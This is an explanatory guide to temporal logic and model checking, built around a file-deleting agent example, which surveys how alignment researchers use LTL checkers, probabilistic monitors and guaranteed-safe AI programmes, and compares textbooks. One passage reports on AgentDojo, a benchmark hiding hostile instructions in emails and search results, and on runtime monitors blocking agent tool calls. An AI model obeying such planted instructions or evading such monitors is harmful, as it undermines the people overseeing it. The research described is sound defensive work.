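# Textbooks, courses and tools for learning temporal logic and model checking

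## What are temporal logic and model checking, and what does it mean to be competent in them?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a situation changes over time. In ordinary logic, one can write that a door is open and an alarm is silent. Temporal logic adds operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so one can also write that the alarm sounds whenever the door opens and keeps sounding until someone closes the door. Computer scientists use these languages to write specifications, which are precise statements of what a system must or must not do. Model checking automatically tests whether a model of the system meets a specification. A model checker takes the model and a temporal logic formula, and either confirms that the formula holds in the model or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the formula.

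Temporal logic predates model checking and came from philosophy. Arthur Prior began developing what he called Tense Logic in the early 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), puzzles about determinism, human freedom and God's foreknowledge drove much of the work. Prior's operators F ("it will at some time be the case that") and G ("it will always be the case that") are still in use. "Next" and "until" came later, and Demri, Goranko and Lange, in *Temporal Logics in Computer Science*, credit them to Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral thesis. In 1977 the Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for reasoning about programs that run without end and keep responding to their surroundings. Harel and Vardi (2012), in *Amir Pnueli*, recall that most people then thought program verification was hopeless.

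Model checking followed in the early 1980s. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis and a colleague in France found that a program could settle such questions by searching a finite model, whereas earlier methods needed a proof written by hand. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe the first reaction as mostly confusion and disinterest in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*.

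### The example: an agent that deletes files

For example, a software agent that cleans up a file system must ask a person before it deletes anything. The example uses three atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false in each state: *r* means the agent is waiting for an answer to its request, *a* means the person has approved, and *d* means the agent is deleting files. The agent has four states and starts in idle.

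| State | What is true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | nothing | waiting |
| waiting | r | waiting, approved |
| approved | a | deleting |
| deleting | d | idle |

A second version of the agent has a fault: one extra step, from waiting straight to deleting.

Each version is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, the allowed steps between states, and a label on each state listing the atomic propositions true in it. A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows allowed steps. Its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels. If the agent cycles through idle, waiting, approved and deleting, the trace is ∅ {r} {a} {d} ∅ {r} {a} {d} …, where ∅ means that none of the three propositions is true.

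Infinite runs may look odd for an agent that finishes its work and stops. The usual theory covers that case with a small device. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, add a stop state whose only step leads back to itself, so that a finished run becomes an infinite one in which nothing more happens. (A variant, LTLf, reads the formulas over finite traces instead.)

### The operators of LTL

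Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of single traces. Its formulas combine atomic propositions using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if, then) and five temporal operators. The table counts positions in the trace from 0.

| Formula | True of a trace exactly when | A short trace on which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X r ("next r") | r is true at position 1 | ∅ {r} … |
| F a ("eventually a") | a is true at some position, 0 included | ∅ {r} {a} … |
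| G ¬d ("always not d") | d is false at every position | ∅ {r} {r} {r} and so on, waiting forever |
| ¬d U a ("not d until a") | a is true at some position k, and d is false at every position before k | ∅ {r} {a} {d} … |
| ¬d W a ("not d, weak until a") | ¬d U a is true, or d is false at every position | ∅ {r} {r} {r} and so on, waiting forever |

A finite prefix of a trace can be enough to establish that an X, F or U formula holds, whatever follows. It is never enough for a G formula, because a later position can always violate it.

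Operators can be nested. For example, G(r → F a) is true if, at every position where r is true, a is true at that position or a later one. Only X and U are basic, and Merz's *An introduction to model checking* defines the others from them: F φ is short for true U φ, G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Two points in these definitions confuse beginners. First, U requires the awaited event to happen and W does not, so on the trace in which the agent waits forever, ¬d W a is true and ¬d U a is false. Second, as *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) stresses, LTL describes the order of events and has no notion of duration. F a ("eventually a") sets no deadline, so it is true whether the approval arrives immediately or after ten million steps.

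### Two requirements, checked by hand

The first requirement is that the agent deletes nothing before approval. In LTL this is ¬d W a. We use W (weak until) because an agent that never gets approval and never deletes anything still meets the requirement.

The faulty agent can go from idle to waiting to deleting, which produces a trace that begins ∅ {r} {d}. The trace satisfies ¬d W a only if d is false at every position, or if a is true at some position k and d is false at every position before k. The first condition fails because d is true at position 2. The second fails because a is false at positions 0, 1 and 2, so k would have to be at least 3, and d is already true at position 2. Every run that begins this way therefore violates the formula.

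Baier and Katoen base their definition of a safety property on that last fact. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens. Formally, every trace that breaks it has a finite "bad prefix", a beginning that breaks the property however the trace continues. Their example, that a cash machine must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN, has the same form as the deletion rule. They also point out that one cannot check such a rule by looking at reachable states one at a time. In the agent's case, the same four states are reachable with or without the faulty step, and whether the deleting state is harmless depends on how the agent got there.

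The second requirement, G(r → F a), is that every request is eventually approved. If the agent goes from idle to waiting and stays there, the trace is ∅ {r} {r} {r} and so on. At position 1, r is true, so F a must also be true there, but a never becomes true and the requirement fails. This time no finite part of the run proves the failure, because the approval could still arrive after a million steps of waiting. The requirement is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies such a property, so only an infinite run can violate it.

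A specification needs both safety and liveness properties because, as Baier and Katoen remark, a system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, an agent that waits forever satisfies ¬d W a.

The sound version of the agent can also wait for ever, because its normal design includes a step from waiting to waiting. This happens if the person never answers, and the model contains no assumption about that person. Checking liveness usually requires such an assumption. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a paper on machine-generated proofs of temporal properties, explains that one must first rule out degenerate runs in which nothing happens or irrelevant events repeat in a loop. Here the assumption could be ¬F G r, meaning that no request stays pending for ever. With this assumption, the sound agent meets the second requirement, since it can leave waiting only through approval. The faulty agent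 still fails, because it can cycle through idle, waiting and deleting without ever reaching an approval.

### What CTL, MDPs and PCTL add

An LTL formula holds in a model when it is true of every run, so a formula and its negation can both fail. In the sound agent, F d fails because of the endless wait, and G ¬d fails because normal runs delete files. Computation tree logic (CTL) distinguishes "all" from "some" explicitly by putting A (on all futures) or E (on some future) in front of each temporal operator. From idle, EF d is true because a deletion is possible, but AF d is false because a deletion is not inevitable. AG(r → EF a) means that every request may still get an approval, and it is true of the sound agent although G(r → F a) is not. If i means "the agent is idle", AG EF i means that every reachable state has some way back to idle. Clarke and colleagues give a property of this form,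 that a system can always be restarted, as one that LTL cannot express. Merz notes that no CTL formula corresponds to the LTL formula F G v, "from some point on, v stays true", so each logic can express properties that the other cannot.

Neither logic can express probabilities, and often we want to know how likely a bad event is. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance decides their outcomes. Suppose that in the waiting state the agent may either hold or go ahead. If it holds, approval comes at the next step with probability 0.2, and otherwise it is still waiting. If it goes ahead, it deletes. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes. PCTL, a relative of CTL, puts bounds on probabilities. For example, P≥0.99 [¬d W a] says that the probability of no deletion before approval is at least 0.99. In an MDP, the probability must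 meet the bound under every policy, as *The P operator*, a manual page for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, explains. The formula is false in this example because the probability is 0 if the agent goes ahead. One can also ask for the highest probability that any policy achieves, which here is 1, and PRISM can then produce a policy that reaches it, such as always holding. Interest in this use grew with time, according to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), and people now derive controllers for planning and scheduling from a temporal formula. A property that holds with probability 1 may still fail on some runs. An agent that always holds gets its approval with probability 1, because the chance of waiting n more steps is 0.8 to the power n, which approaches 0 as n grows. But the endless wait is still a run of the model, so AF a is false.

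### What a verdict covers

A model checker checks a model of a system, so its result may not hold for the system itself. *Model Checking*, an earlier tutorial by Merz, illustrates this with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which was designed to let two parties, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity and agree on a secret over an insecure network. About 17 years after the protocol was published, a researcher used model checking to find a severe flaw in it. Merz's model contains only Alice, Bob and an intruder, with one run of the protocol for each honest party and an intruder who can remember a single message. The model checker SPIN found the attack in a fraction of a second. Alice starts a conversation with the intruder, who uses her messages to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. When Bob's name is added to the second message, all the formulas Merz checks hold. Merz notes that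 this does not prove the protocol correct, since the model leaves out, for instance, several runs that interfere with one another.

Models are small because the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. In *An introduction to model checking*, the model of a toy lift has 6,151 states with four floors and 194,556 with six. SPIN took about 10 seconds to check simple assertions on the six-floor lift, and about 77 seconds to check that the lift eventually serves every request for the first floor.

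A simplification in the model may hide a real fault, or it may produce a counterexample that can't occur in the real system. The model can also become outdated. *TLA-Verus* observes that nothing requires programmers to revise the model when they change the code, so a guarantee that once applied to the program may no longer apply.

### Four levels of competence

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), a survey of professionals in Europe and North America, asked respondents to rate their experience of temporal logic on a scale: none, studied in a course, applied in a lab, applied once in engineering practice, or applied several times. This scale measures exposure, and someone can finish a course and still confuse U with W. *Teaching Logic to Information Systems Students* (2015) is closer to what is needed here because it lists what practitioners must be able to do: read and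 write formal specifications, turn informal ones into formal ones, analyse them for gaps and contradictions, reason about them, and check a system against them. The four levels below also describe competence by what a person can do. They are a working division, and each is marked by a task on the file-deleting agent.

The first skill is reading formulas. For example, a learner should be able to tell whether ¬d W a is true of a run that begins idle, waiting, approved, deleting, idle, waiting, deleting. It is true, although nobody approved the second deletion, because the approval satisfies the weak until and nothing later can undo that. Someone who answers "false" has judged the run by the English sentence "no deletion before approval", which is vaguer than the formula. The learner should also be able to explain why the formula is true of an agent that waits forever.

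At the second level, a person can write formulas, for example by turning "every deletion needs an approval of its own" into LTL. One good answer is (¬d W a) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W a)). The first part covers the time up to the first approval. The second part applies the same rule again from the step after each deletion, so it catches the run in the previous paragraph. The formula assumes that d is true for exactly one step per deletion, as in the four-state model. If a deletion could last two steps, the formula would reject even one that the person had approved, so a competent writer asks how long a deletion can last.

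The third level is modelling and checking a small system. The learner gets a description of the agent in ordinary words, without a table of states, and has to build the model in a tool's input language, check both requirements and interpret the results. For the faulty agent, the tool should return a run such as idle, waiting, deleting. The learner removes the faulty step and runs the check again. Baier and Katoen prove that removing steps can only remove traces, so any LTL property that held before still holds, as long as every state still has a next state. The second requirement still fails, and the learner has to decide whether the agent, the formula or the model is at fault, state the missing assumption about the person, and defend it. The learner also confirms that the model can still reach the deleting state, because otherwise the first requirement is trivially true. Merz's tutorial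 recommends such "sanity checks" for the same purpose.

At the fourth level, a person can extend the methods when the existing ones do not fit. Suppose many copies of the agent share one person who approves requests. With n copies there can be up to 4ⁿ combinations of states, which is about a million for ten agents and about a trillion for twenty. Checking one value of n after another can never show that the deletion rule holds for every n. Clarke and colleagues report that in many situations, a question about systems of every size can be reduced to a check on one system of fixed size. Someone at this level can find such a reduction for the agents and prove that a fault in any larger group would also appear in the small one.

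## Which of these skills does alignment research use?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers use temporal logic to write rules that a program checks while an agent runs, to calculate how likely an agent is to stay safe in an abstract model, and to train agents to satisfy formulas. Some also use it to try to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees. Most of this work needs the second and third levels of competence, writing formulas and modelling a small system. The fourth level matters to people who build the tools or work on guarantees.

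### Rules checked while an agent runs

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The model produces a request, such as one to refund $50, and ordinary software carries it out, so a program can inspect each request before it takes effect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents such a checker, ContrAgent. Its rules are written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces.

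One of their rules for refunds has three parts: an approval must occur, no refund may come before it, and no refund may exceed $42. With *p* for approval and *f* for refund, the rule is (¬f U p) ∧ G(f → amount ≤ 42). The comparison counts as an atomic proposition because the checker can compute its truth value for every call. If a supervisor has approved and the agent proposes a $50 refund, the checker rejects the call before any money moves and sends the model a short explanation, because nothing that happens later can repair a broken G formula. Since U requires an approval to occur, a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours fails the rule when it ends, though it would pass with W.

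Each rule also has a second formula that states an assumption about the environment. The file-deleting agent needed one about the person who gives approval, and a refund agent may need one about the service that supplies authorisations. If that service fails, the checker reports a failed assumption rather than a fault in the agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested the checker on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, where a written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. Without a guard, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but handled only 32% of the forbidden ones safely. With the checker, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure into the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and having a second model judge every call gave 24% and 98%. Both of these methods blocked many legitimate requests. SOPBench's procedures suit formulas because they already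 consist of explicit conditions and thresholds. The checker did less well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in emails and search results. In a replay of recorded runs, it cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call.

Blocking can also do harm. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) checked similar rules on seven models. When the software blocked a bad call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it, compliance rose in five of the seven. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst of the three settings for four models, because an agent cannot recover once its run has ended.

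Writing such rules takes the second level of competence, and much of the difficulty is in defining the atomic propositions. In *MENTOR* (2026), another LTL rule system for tool-using agents, the rule's author ties each proposition to a tool and a true-or-false test on the call. A rule about one particular order needs a test that the call concerns that order. Without it, approval of one customer's refund also unlocks another's, even if the temporal operators are correct. Building the checker takes the fourth level. Xiao and colleagues had to define a verdict for unfinished sessions and prove when it agrees with the final verdict.

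### Why runs that end call for LTLf

LTL defines truth on infinite traces, but an agent's session may consist of only twenty tool calls. The difference matters most for rules with "eventually". For example, the rule G(f → F c), where *c* means that the agent confirms a refund to the customer, is a liveness property, so on infinite traces a checker could never report a missing confirmation. LTLf treats the last call as the end of the trace, so the formula is false if the confirmation has not come by then.

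Before a session ends, ContrAgent classifies the formula as true whatever follows, false whatever follows, true so far, or false so far. It blocks a call only if the formula would then be false whatever follows. After a refund without a confirmation, the formula is only false so far, and no checker can block a missing action in advance, so ContrAgent lets the session continue, reminds the agent of the missing confirmation when the session is about to close, and records a failure if none comes.

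LTLf also needs simpler automata than full LTL. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton reads one event at a time, and the state in which it stops determines the verdict. Checking full LTL normally uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, a condition that can't be evaluated on a session that has ended.

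Adding Baier and Katoen's stop state, which repeats forever, would also turn a session into an infinite trace. But someone has to decide which propositions are true in that state, and this choice can change the verdict.

Some formulas change meaning between LTL and LTLf. In LTL, X ¬d and ¬X d are equivalent. In LTLf, X φ requires a next position to exist, so they differ at the end of a trace. For example, if d means that the agent deletes something, both G(d → X ¬d) and G(d → ¬X d) express in LTL that the agent never deletes twice in a row. In LTLf, if a session ends with a deletion but never has two in a row, the first formula is false and the second is true. Similarly, G F p ("p again and again") and F G p ("from some point on, always p") mean different things on infinite traces, but on a finite trace both mean that p is true at the last position. LTL remains the right choice for a system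 with no planned end, such as a power grid controller.

### Probabilistic model checking of an abstract agent

A rule that blocks the offending call can act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and leaves to fetch a parcel. The rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot doesn't break the rule until the ten minutes are up, so a useful monitor has to estimate the risk of a violation earlier.

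Model checking an agent starts with deciding what counts as a state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes states made of the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with propositions such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Some systems it covers treat the language model as a component that may produce any output. Checking such a model shows what could happen, but a language model could do almost anything, so it is often more useful to ask how probable the bad runs are.

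Wang and colleagues use a Markov chain, a model in which the next state is random and its probability depends only on the current state. They choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and define each state by which of these facts are true. Then they record runs and count how often each step between states occurs. The stove came on in 31 of 184 steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", so that step gets a probability of about 17%. They add 1 to the count of every step that the domain allows, since a step missing from the recordings may still be possible.

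While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. In one example this probability is 0.86, below the user's threshold of 0.9, so the software adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before leaving. In household tests with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of the unmonitored agent's level.

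This work is at the third level and uses PCTL. The safety requirement starts as the CTL formula AG ¬unsafe. CTL cannot express probabilities, so Wang and colleagues had to take the part that describes a single run, G ¬unsafe, and use a PCTL query for the probability that a run satisfies it. One of their traffic rules requires a car to set off within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. To check deadlines like this one, they added a countdown to the model and a "violation" state that the model enters if time runs out. The deadline then becomes the safety property that the model never reaches that state. The abstraction for the household agent took about 200 lines of Python.

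The probabilities are less trustworthy than the warnings. The driving models are built from 30 recorded runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is far fewer than a formal error bound requires. The chain's next state also depends only on its current state, whereas a language model's next action may depend on the whole conversation. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this second problem by considering only policies that depend on the current state alone. Fixing such a policy in an MDP removes every choice and leaves a Markov chain. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, then computes the exact probability that the chain satisfies a PCTL property.

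### Training agents towards a formula

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, so someone has to express the goal as numbers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must patrol between two points and avoid obstacles. A reward function for this task is hard to write and may not match the real aim. In LTL, with *x* and *y* for the two points and *o* for touching an obstacle, the goal is G F x ∧ G F y ∧ G ¬o.

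A common method turns a temporal logic formula into a Büchi automaton, tracks the automaton's state alongside the agent's, and rewards visits to accepting states. Its users have to understand both the formula and the automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes an agent that learns its own measure of progress without access to the automaton, which removes part of that burden.

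For language models, Elkoussy and Perez turn weighted rules over finite traces into a score, which is 1 minus the share of the total weight that belongs to broken rules. If three rules weigh 3, 2 and 1 and a run breaks the second, the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Partial credit matters in training because a model that gets zero for every imperfect run learns little from those runs. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 short tasks. On types of task not seen in training, correct answers rose by 38 percentage points and compliance with the rules by 17.5. These gains cannot be credited to the rules alone, because the score made up only half of the reward. A quarter came from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference run.

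Training requires LTL or LTLf at the second level, and misreading a formula does more harm there than in monitoring. One of Elkoussy and Perez's sample rules is G(search → F cite), which means that the agent eventually cites something after every search. An agent that never searches satisfies this rule, so training could produce such an agent if the rule were the whole reward. Their procedures prevent this by also including rules on how often the agent must call each tool.

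### Programmes that seek guarantees

The most ambitious work aims to prove that an AI system is safe, or to prove a bound on the probability of harm, before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the file-deleting example, the MDP is the world model, P≥0.99 [¬d W a] is the specification, and PRISM is the verifier. The paper names PCTL as one suitable logic. It ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. The deletion rule would be at level 3, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties.

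ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's programme page gives the budget as £59 million, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. One example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. PCTL can state a limit on a probability, but it cannot compare two courses of action.

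The programme also aims to model systems whose states are neither finite nor discrete, whereas textbook model checking assumes finite models. The theory projects on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include one on types for probabilistic programs and one that uses category theory, a branch of abstract algebra. This work is at the fourth level, and it requires a good deal of mathematics besides temporal logic.

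The programme's aim has changed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said they had stopped a strand that was to train specialised AI models because they expected ordinary progress to supply many of the same abilities soon. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The applications now centre on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Someone who joins today would therefore mostly help to verify what AI systems produce, and verifying the systems themselves is now a smaller part of the work.

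### Do the skills repay an alignment researcher's time?

Supporters argue that somebody has to state precisely what an AI system must not do, whatever method then enforces it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the system should optimise. That is a good argument for precision but a weaker one for temporal logic, because a reward model learned from human ratings is also a formal account and requires no formulas. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that probabilistic temporal logics can express some properties that reward functions typically cannot. People can also inspect a formula, which they usually can't do with a learned reward model.

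Critics object first that proving something about a model establishes little about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not address the other 80%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

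*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that every model is imperfect but replies that an inexact model can still be safe to rely on, as long as it allows everything the real system might do. It may also allow more. This is Baier and Katoen's result about removing steps, applied in reverse. If every trace of the real system is also a trace of the model, any LTL formula that holds in the model holds in the system. However, the extra behavior can make a requirement fail in the model, as when the sound file-deleting agent failed its liveness requirement only because the model let the approving person never answer. The paper also proposes a monitor that switches to a simpler backup system when observations stray from the model's predictions. Neither answer includes a way to show that a model allows everything the real system might do, which is what Hatfield-Dodds wants to see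 shown.

The objection is much weaker against rules checked at run time. ContrAgent reads the actual record of tool calls, so it needs no model of the agent. Its verdicts apply to calls the agent really made, though they don't guarantee anything about future runs.

The second objection is that the hardest requirements cannot be written as formulas. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. The temporal part of a rule against misinformation is trivial: if *m* means "the system is misinforming someone", the rule is G ¬m. The whole difficulty is deciding when *m* is true. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same problem with "harm". A rule could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a neural network could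 supply the truth value of such a proposition, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the network.

Supporters respond by choosing narrower rules that err on the side of caution. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, it is enough to forbid any virus with a protein that could let it into a human cell. Such a rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies. The paper also concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain, and that the approach does not try to shape an advanced system's goals.

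The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain part of a varied portfolio, and the supporters ask for serious investment without promising success. No study has measured how much these skills help alignment researchers, so the following is a judgement. The second level is worth reaching for anyone who works on agents that call tools, because the forbidden events are easy to observe there and the benefits have been measured. The third is worth reaching for anyone who wants to estimate risks before they occur. Researchers who study deception or a model's values will get little from either level until someone can tell whether a model is deceiving in a given state.

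## Which textbook should a learner start with?

A learner with no background in theoretical computer science should start with Huth and Ryan's *Logic in Computer Science* (second edition, 2004), whose third chapter introduces LTL, CTL and a model checker in 84 pages. Someone who already knows automata theory and reads proofs comfortably can go straight to Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking*, which is 975 pages long and, unlike Huth and Ryan's book, covers probability. No study has compared what readers of each book can do afterwards, so this advice is a judgement based on the books' contents, the knowledge they require and a few reviews.

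### Huth and Ryan: a short way in

Huth and Ryan assume only elementary arithmetic and basic set notation. Their six chapters cover propositional logic, predicate logic, model checking, proofs about programs, modal logics, and binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large sets of states. According to a diagram in the preface, every later chapter needs the core of chapter 1, and only chapter 6 needs chapter 3. The core leaves out sections 1.4.3 to 1.6.2, which contain the soundness and completeness proofs, normal forms and algorithms for satisfiability. A beginner can therefore read to page 44, skip predicate logic and continue with the model checking chapter on page 172, about 130 pages in all. Someone who already knows propositional logic can start at page 172.

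Chapter 3, *Verification by model checking*, starts from three things that any verification method needs: a language for describing the system, a language for stating its properties, and a procedure for deciding whether the description satisfies them. It introduces LTL first, on page 175, and the model checker NuSMV on page 191, so readers can run formulas soon after learning to read them.

The main example is mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource that they must never use at the same time. Each process is idle, trying to get the resource, or using it. Huth and Ryan's first model satisfies this safety property but violates the liveness property that a process that tries will eventually succeed. The model does not record who asked first, so the same process can win every time. The liveness property has the same form as G(r → F a), the rule that every request eventually gets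 an approval, and it fails for a similar reason, because the model allows a run in which someone waits forever. Huth and Ryan repair the model by splitting the state in which both processes are trying into two. A review of the second edition of *Logic in Computer Science* praises the failed first attempt, since in practice nobody finds the perfect model on the first try.

Another example is the puzzle of a ferryman who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The reader asks NuSMV to check the claim that no safe crossing exists, and the counterexample is a plan for crossing safely. The same method works for any planning problem with a finite model.

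CTL follows on page 207, then a comparison of the two logics, then the model-checking algorithms on pages 221 to 238. A first reader can skip the next seven pages, which prove the CTL algorithm correct.

For the second edition of *Logic in Computer Science*, Huth and Ryan completely restructured the model-checking chapter, which now opens with LTL and uses NuSMV throughout. In the first edition, reviewed by Van Raamsdonk (2001), the chapter opens with CTL and treats other logics as alternatives to it. A cheap copy of the first edition is therefore a poor substitute for anyone who wants to learn LTL.

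Van Raamsdonk's remarks on the style probably still apply, since the second edition aimed to preserve the original approach. She calls the book more textual than mathematical and finds that this suits computer scientists. But she notes that some definitions sit inside the running text, so readers sometimes have to read a passage twice to see where a definition begins and ends. This matters for temporal operators, where a single word such as "before" changes the meaning. A University of York reviewer, in a short review of *Logic in Computer Science* (2000), likes that good examples come before the symbols.

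The book has no section on probability, MDPs or PCTL, and no separate section on safety and liveness. It also has none on automata over infinite traces, although the LTL algorithm at the end of chapter 3 uses such an automaton. Chapter 5 is about what each of several agents knows, with puzzles about wise men and muddy children. The word "agents" may attract an alignment researcher, but van Raamsdonk says that after reading the chapter she still did not know exactly what an agent is.

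### Baier and Katoen, chapter by chapter

Baier and Katoen expect more from the reader. Katoen expects students in his 2025 course at RWTH Aachen, which uses the book, to have basic knowledge of automata theory, logic, discrete mathematics, complexity theory, and algorithms and data structures. The book's appendix (pages 909 to 930) summarises what the reader needs from these areas as a reminder, but it is too short to teach them.

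| Chapter | Pages | What it covers | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 System Verification | 1–18 | what model checking is, its strengths and weaknesses | nothing |
| 2 Modelling Concurrent Systems | 19–88 | transition systems, programs that run in parallel, why the number of states explodes | nothing |
| 3 Linear-Time Properties | 89–150 | traces, safety, liveness, fairness | 2 |
| 4 Regular Properties | 151–228 | finite automata, Büchi automata, checks that use them | 3 |
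| 5 Linear Temporal Logic | 229–312 | LTL and its checking algorithm | 3, and 4 for the algorithm |
| 6 Computation Tree Logic | 313–448 | CTL, its algorithm, binary decision diagrams | 2 and 3, and 5 for the comparison with LTL |
| 7 Equivalences and Abstraction | 449–594 | when two models satisfy the same formulas | 5 and 6 |
| 8 Partial Order Reduction | 595–672 | how to skip redundant orderings of independent steps | 4, 5 and the end of 7 |
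| 9 Timed Automata | 673–744 | models with clocks | 6 |
| 10 Probabilistic Systems | 745–908 | Markov chains, PCTL, MDPs | 6, and 4 and 7 for some sections |

Huth and Ryan begin with formulas, but Baier and Katoen spend two chapters on properties and automata before the first LTL formula. In chapter 3, they define a property as a set of traces. This order is slower, but it makes some later topics much easier, in particular the run-time rule checkers that AI safety researchers build.

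For example, nobody can check the deletion rule, ¬d W a, by looking at the agent's states one at a time. Chapter 4 solves this with a small automaton that keeps track of the relevant part of the past. For the deletion rule, the automaton needs three states: *start*, *cleared* and *bad*. From *start* it moves to *cleared* if it reads an a, moves to *bad* if it reads a d without an a, and otherwise stays put. It never leaves *cleared* or *bad*. To check an agent, we run it alongside the automaton and use a simple graph search to find which pairs of states they can reach. The faulty agent can reach the pair (idle, *start*), then (waiting, *start*), then (deleting, *bad*), so it breaks the rule. The sound agent can't reach any pair that contains *bad*. A run-time checker can use the same automaton without a model of the agent, by feeding it the actual tool calls.

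Some learners can read the chapters out of order. The first section of chapter 5, which defines LTL, requires only chapter 3, and readers don't need Büchi automata until the model-checking algorithm on page 270. Because PCTL is based on CTL, a reader who knows pages 313 to 333 can go straight to Markov chains and PCTL in chapter 10, and leave the sections on LTL and equivalent models for later.

This allows a much shorter route for someone who wants to estimate an agent's risks, as *ProbGuard* does with its household robot:

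- Transition systems: pages 19–34
- Traces, safety and liveness: pages 94–125
- LTL: pages 229–269
- CTL: pages 313–333
- Markov chains and PCTL: pages 747–795
- MDPs: pages 832–868

The total is about 200 pages, or a fifth of the book. The course at Aachen instead covers chapters 1 to 8. That selection includes a good deal about reducing large models but leaves out the probabilistic chapter, so learners who follow only that syllabus won't learn PCTL.

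Reviewers have mostly treated Baier and Katoen's book as something to select from. François Laroussinie's review in *The Computer Journal*, quoted by the book's distributor, describes it as a kind of reference manual from which lecturers can choose parts, and in which students will find many explanations, examples and proofs. Staff of a computer science department read it together for Radboud University's *Model Checking Reading Club*, and one member wanted the proofs to come with an example, or at least the idea of each proof to be shown on one. If university staff want this, a reader working alone probably will too, and can work through each proof on a four-state model such as the file-deleting agent.

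### Errata and answers

The 2008 edition is still the one in use. RWTH Aachen's course for the winter of 2025 uses it with a 16-page list of corrections, *Errata "Principles of Model Checking"* (2013). Most entries fix misprints, but some change the meaning of an operator, and a beginner has no way to notice those. On page 230 the book explains "eventually" as "eventually in the future", which should be "now or eventually in the future". Without the correction, a reader would think that F a is false on a trace where a is true only at position 0. On page 203 a property described as "eventually forever not green" should be "infinitely often green". On page 782 the book explains a nested PCTL formula as meaning that the player will almost surely always win, but it means that within five steps the player reaches a state from which a win is almost sure. Learners may want to copy the corrections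 for chapters 3, 5, 6 and 10 into the margins before starting.

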